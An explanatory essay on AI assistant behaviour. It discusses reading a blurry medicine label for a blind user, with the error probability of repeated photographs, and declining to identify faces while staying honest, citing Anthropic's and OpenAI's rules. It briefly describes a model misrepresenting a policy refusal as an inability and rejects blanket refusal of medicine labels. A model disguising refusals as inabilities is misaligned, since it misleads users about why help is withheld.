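### A blind user and a medicine label

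In OpenAI's approved reply to the blurry pill bottle, the model asks for the name of the medication. A blind person may have sent the photograph because they cannot read the name. The reply is honest but useless to this user, so the model has to suggest a remedy that fits both the problem and what the user can do.

Suppose a user photographs a pill bottle to find out how much each tablet contains. The name "ibuprofen" is legible, but a reflection covers the strength. A good reply would give the name, say that a reflection hides the strength, and ask the user to tilt the bottle away from the light and take another photograph. Directions that rely on touch and position are more useful here than "please send a clearer image".

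The model should not fill in the most common strength. If 80 percent of such bottles contained 200 mg tablets, guessing 200 mg would be wrong one time in five. If a wrong answer did 19 times as much harm as a right answer did good, the model would need to be at least 95 percent sure before answering.

This user also cannot check the reading against the label, as a sighted person can when given a tentative answer. A second photograph can partly make up for this. If the model misreads the number 5 percent of the time and its errors on two photographs are independent, both readings are right in 90.25 percent of cases, and they agree on the same wrong number in at most 0.25 percent. So when the readings agree, the chance of an error is below 0.3 percent. But if the same feature of the label causes the same mistake each time, agreement doesn't lower the chance of an error, which stays at 5 percent.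 Changing the angle and lighting makes the two readings more independent.

Repeated requests for photographs are tiring, particularly for someone who can't see what went wrong with the last one. After two or three failures, the model should suggest other help, such as a pharmacist or a sighted helper. Refusing to read medicine labels at all would avoid misreadings, but the person would still have an unidentified bottle and might guess what it contains.

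### A face the model will not name

A model may recognise a person in a photograph but decline to name them because its developer does not allow it to identify people by their faces. If the model said "I can't tell who this is", it would be falsely presenting a policy as a limit of perception, and the user might waste time looking for a better photograph.

Under Anthropic's rules, Claude doesn't have to explain why it is declining, but it should be open about not helping. It can do this by saying "I don't identify people from their faces." Replying "There is no name in the picture" would fall short of that standard even if true, because it suggests that the missing name is the only obstacle.

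OpenAI's rules are less clear, but the most natural reading is that a model should openly refuse to name a face rather than pretend not to know whose it is. The Model Spec tells the model to "answer as if it did not know the information" if a straightforward answer would reveal information that a higher-level rule protects, and one could read this as permission to pretend. But OpenAI's examples of protected information are hazardous knowledge and confidential instructions, and the Model Spec ranks an open refusal above any lie. Its privacy section has no example with a photograph, but when a user asks for a mayor's personal phone number, the approved reply openly refuses.

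An open refusal can still reveal information. If a model says "I recognise this person but won't name them", the user learns that the person is probably well known, which could matter if the photograph shows someone in hiding. OpenAI addresses the same problem with an example in which a model has a confidential instruction never to use the word "delve". The model declines to confirm whether its instructions contain the word, and would decline even if they didn't, so the refusal reveals nothing. Similarly, a model that gives the same reply about every face doesn't reveal whether it recognised the person. It also doesn't have to work out whether it did, so the reply is true either way.

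A model can truthfully claim that it never identifies people from their faces only if the developer applies that policy consistently. If the model names actors but declines to name everyone else, it would have to describe the actual rule, for example that it names only some public figures. It should also avoid "I can't identify this person", because "can't" could mean either that the model isn't allowed to or that it doesn't know who the person is.
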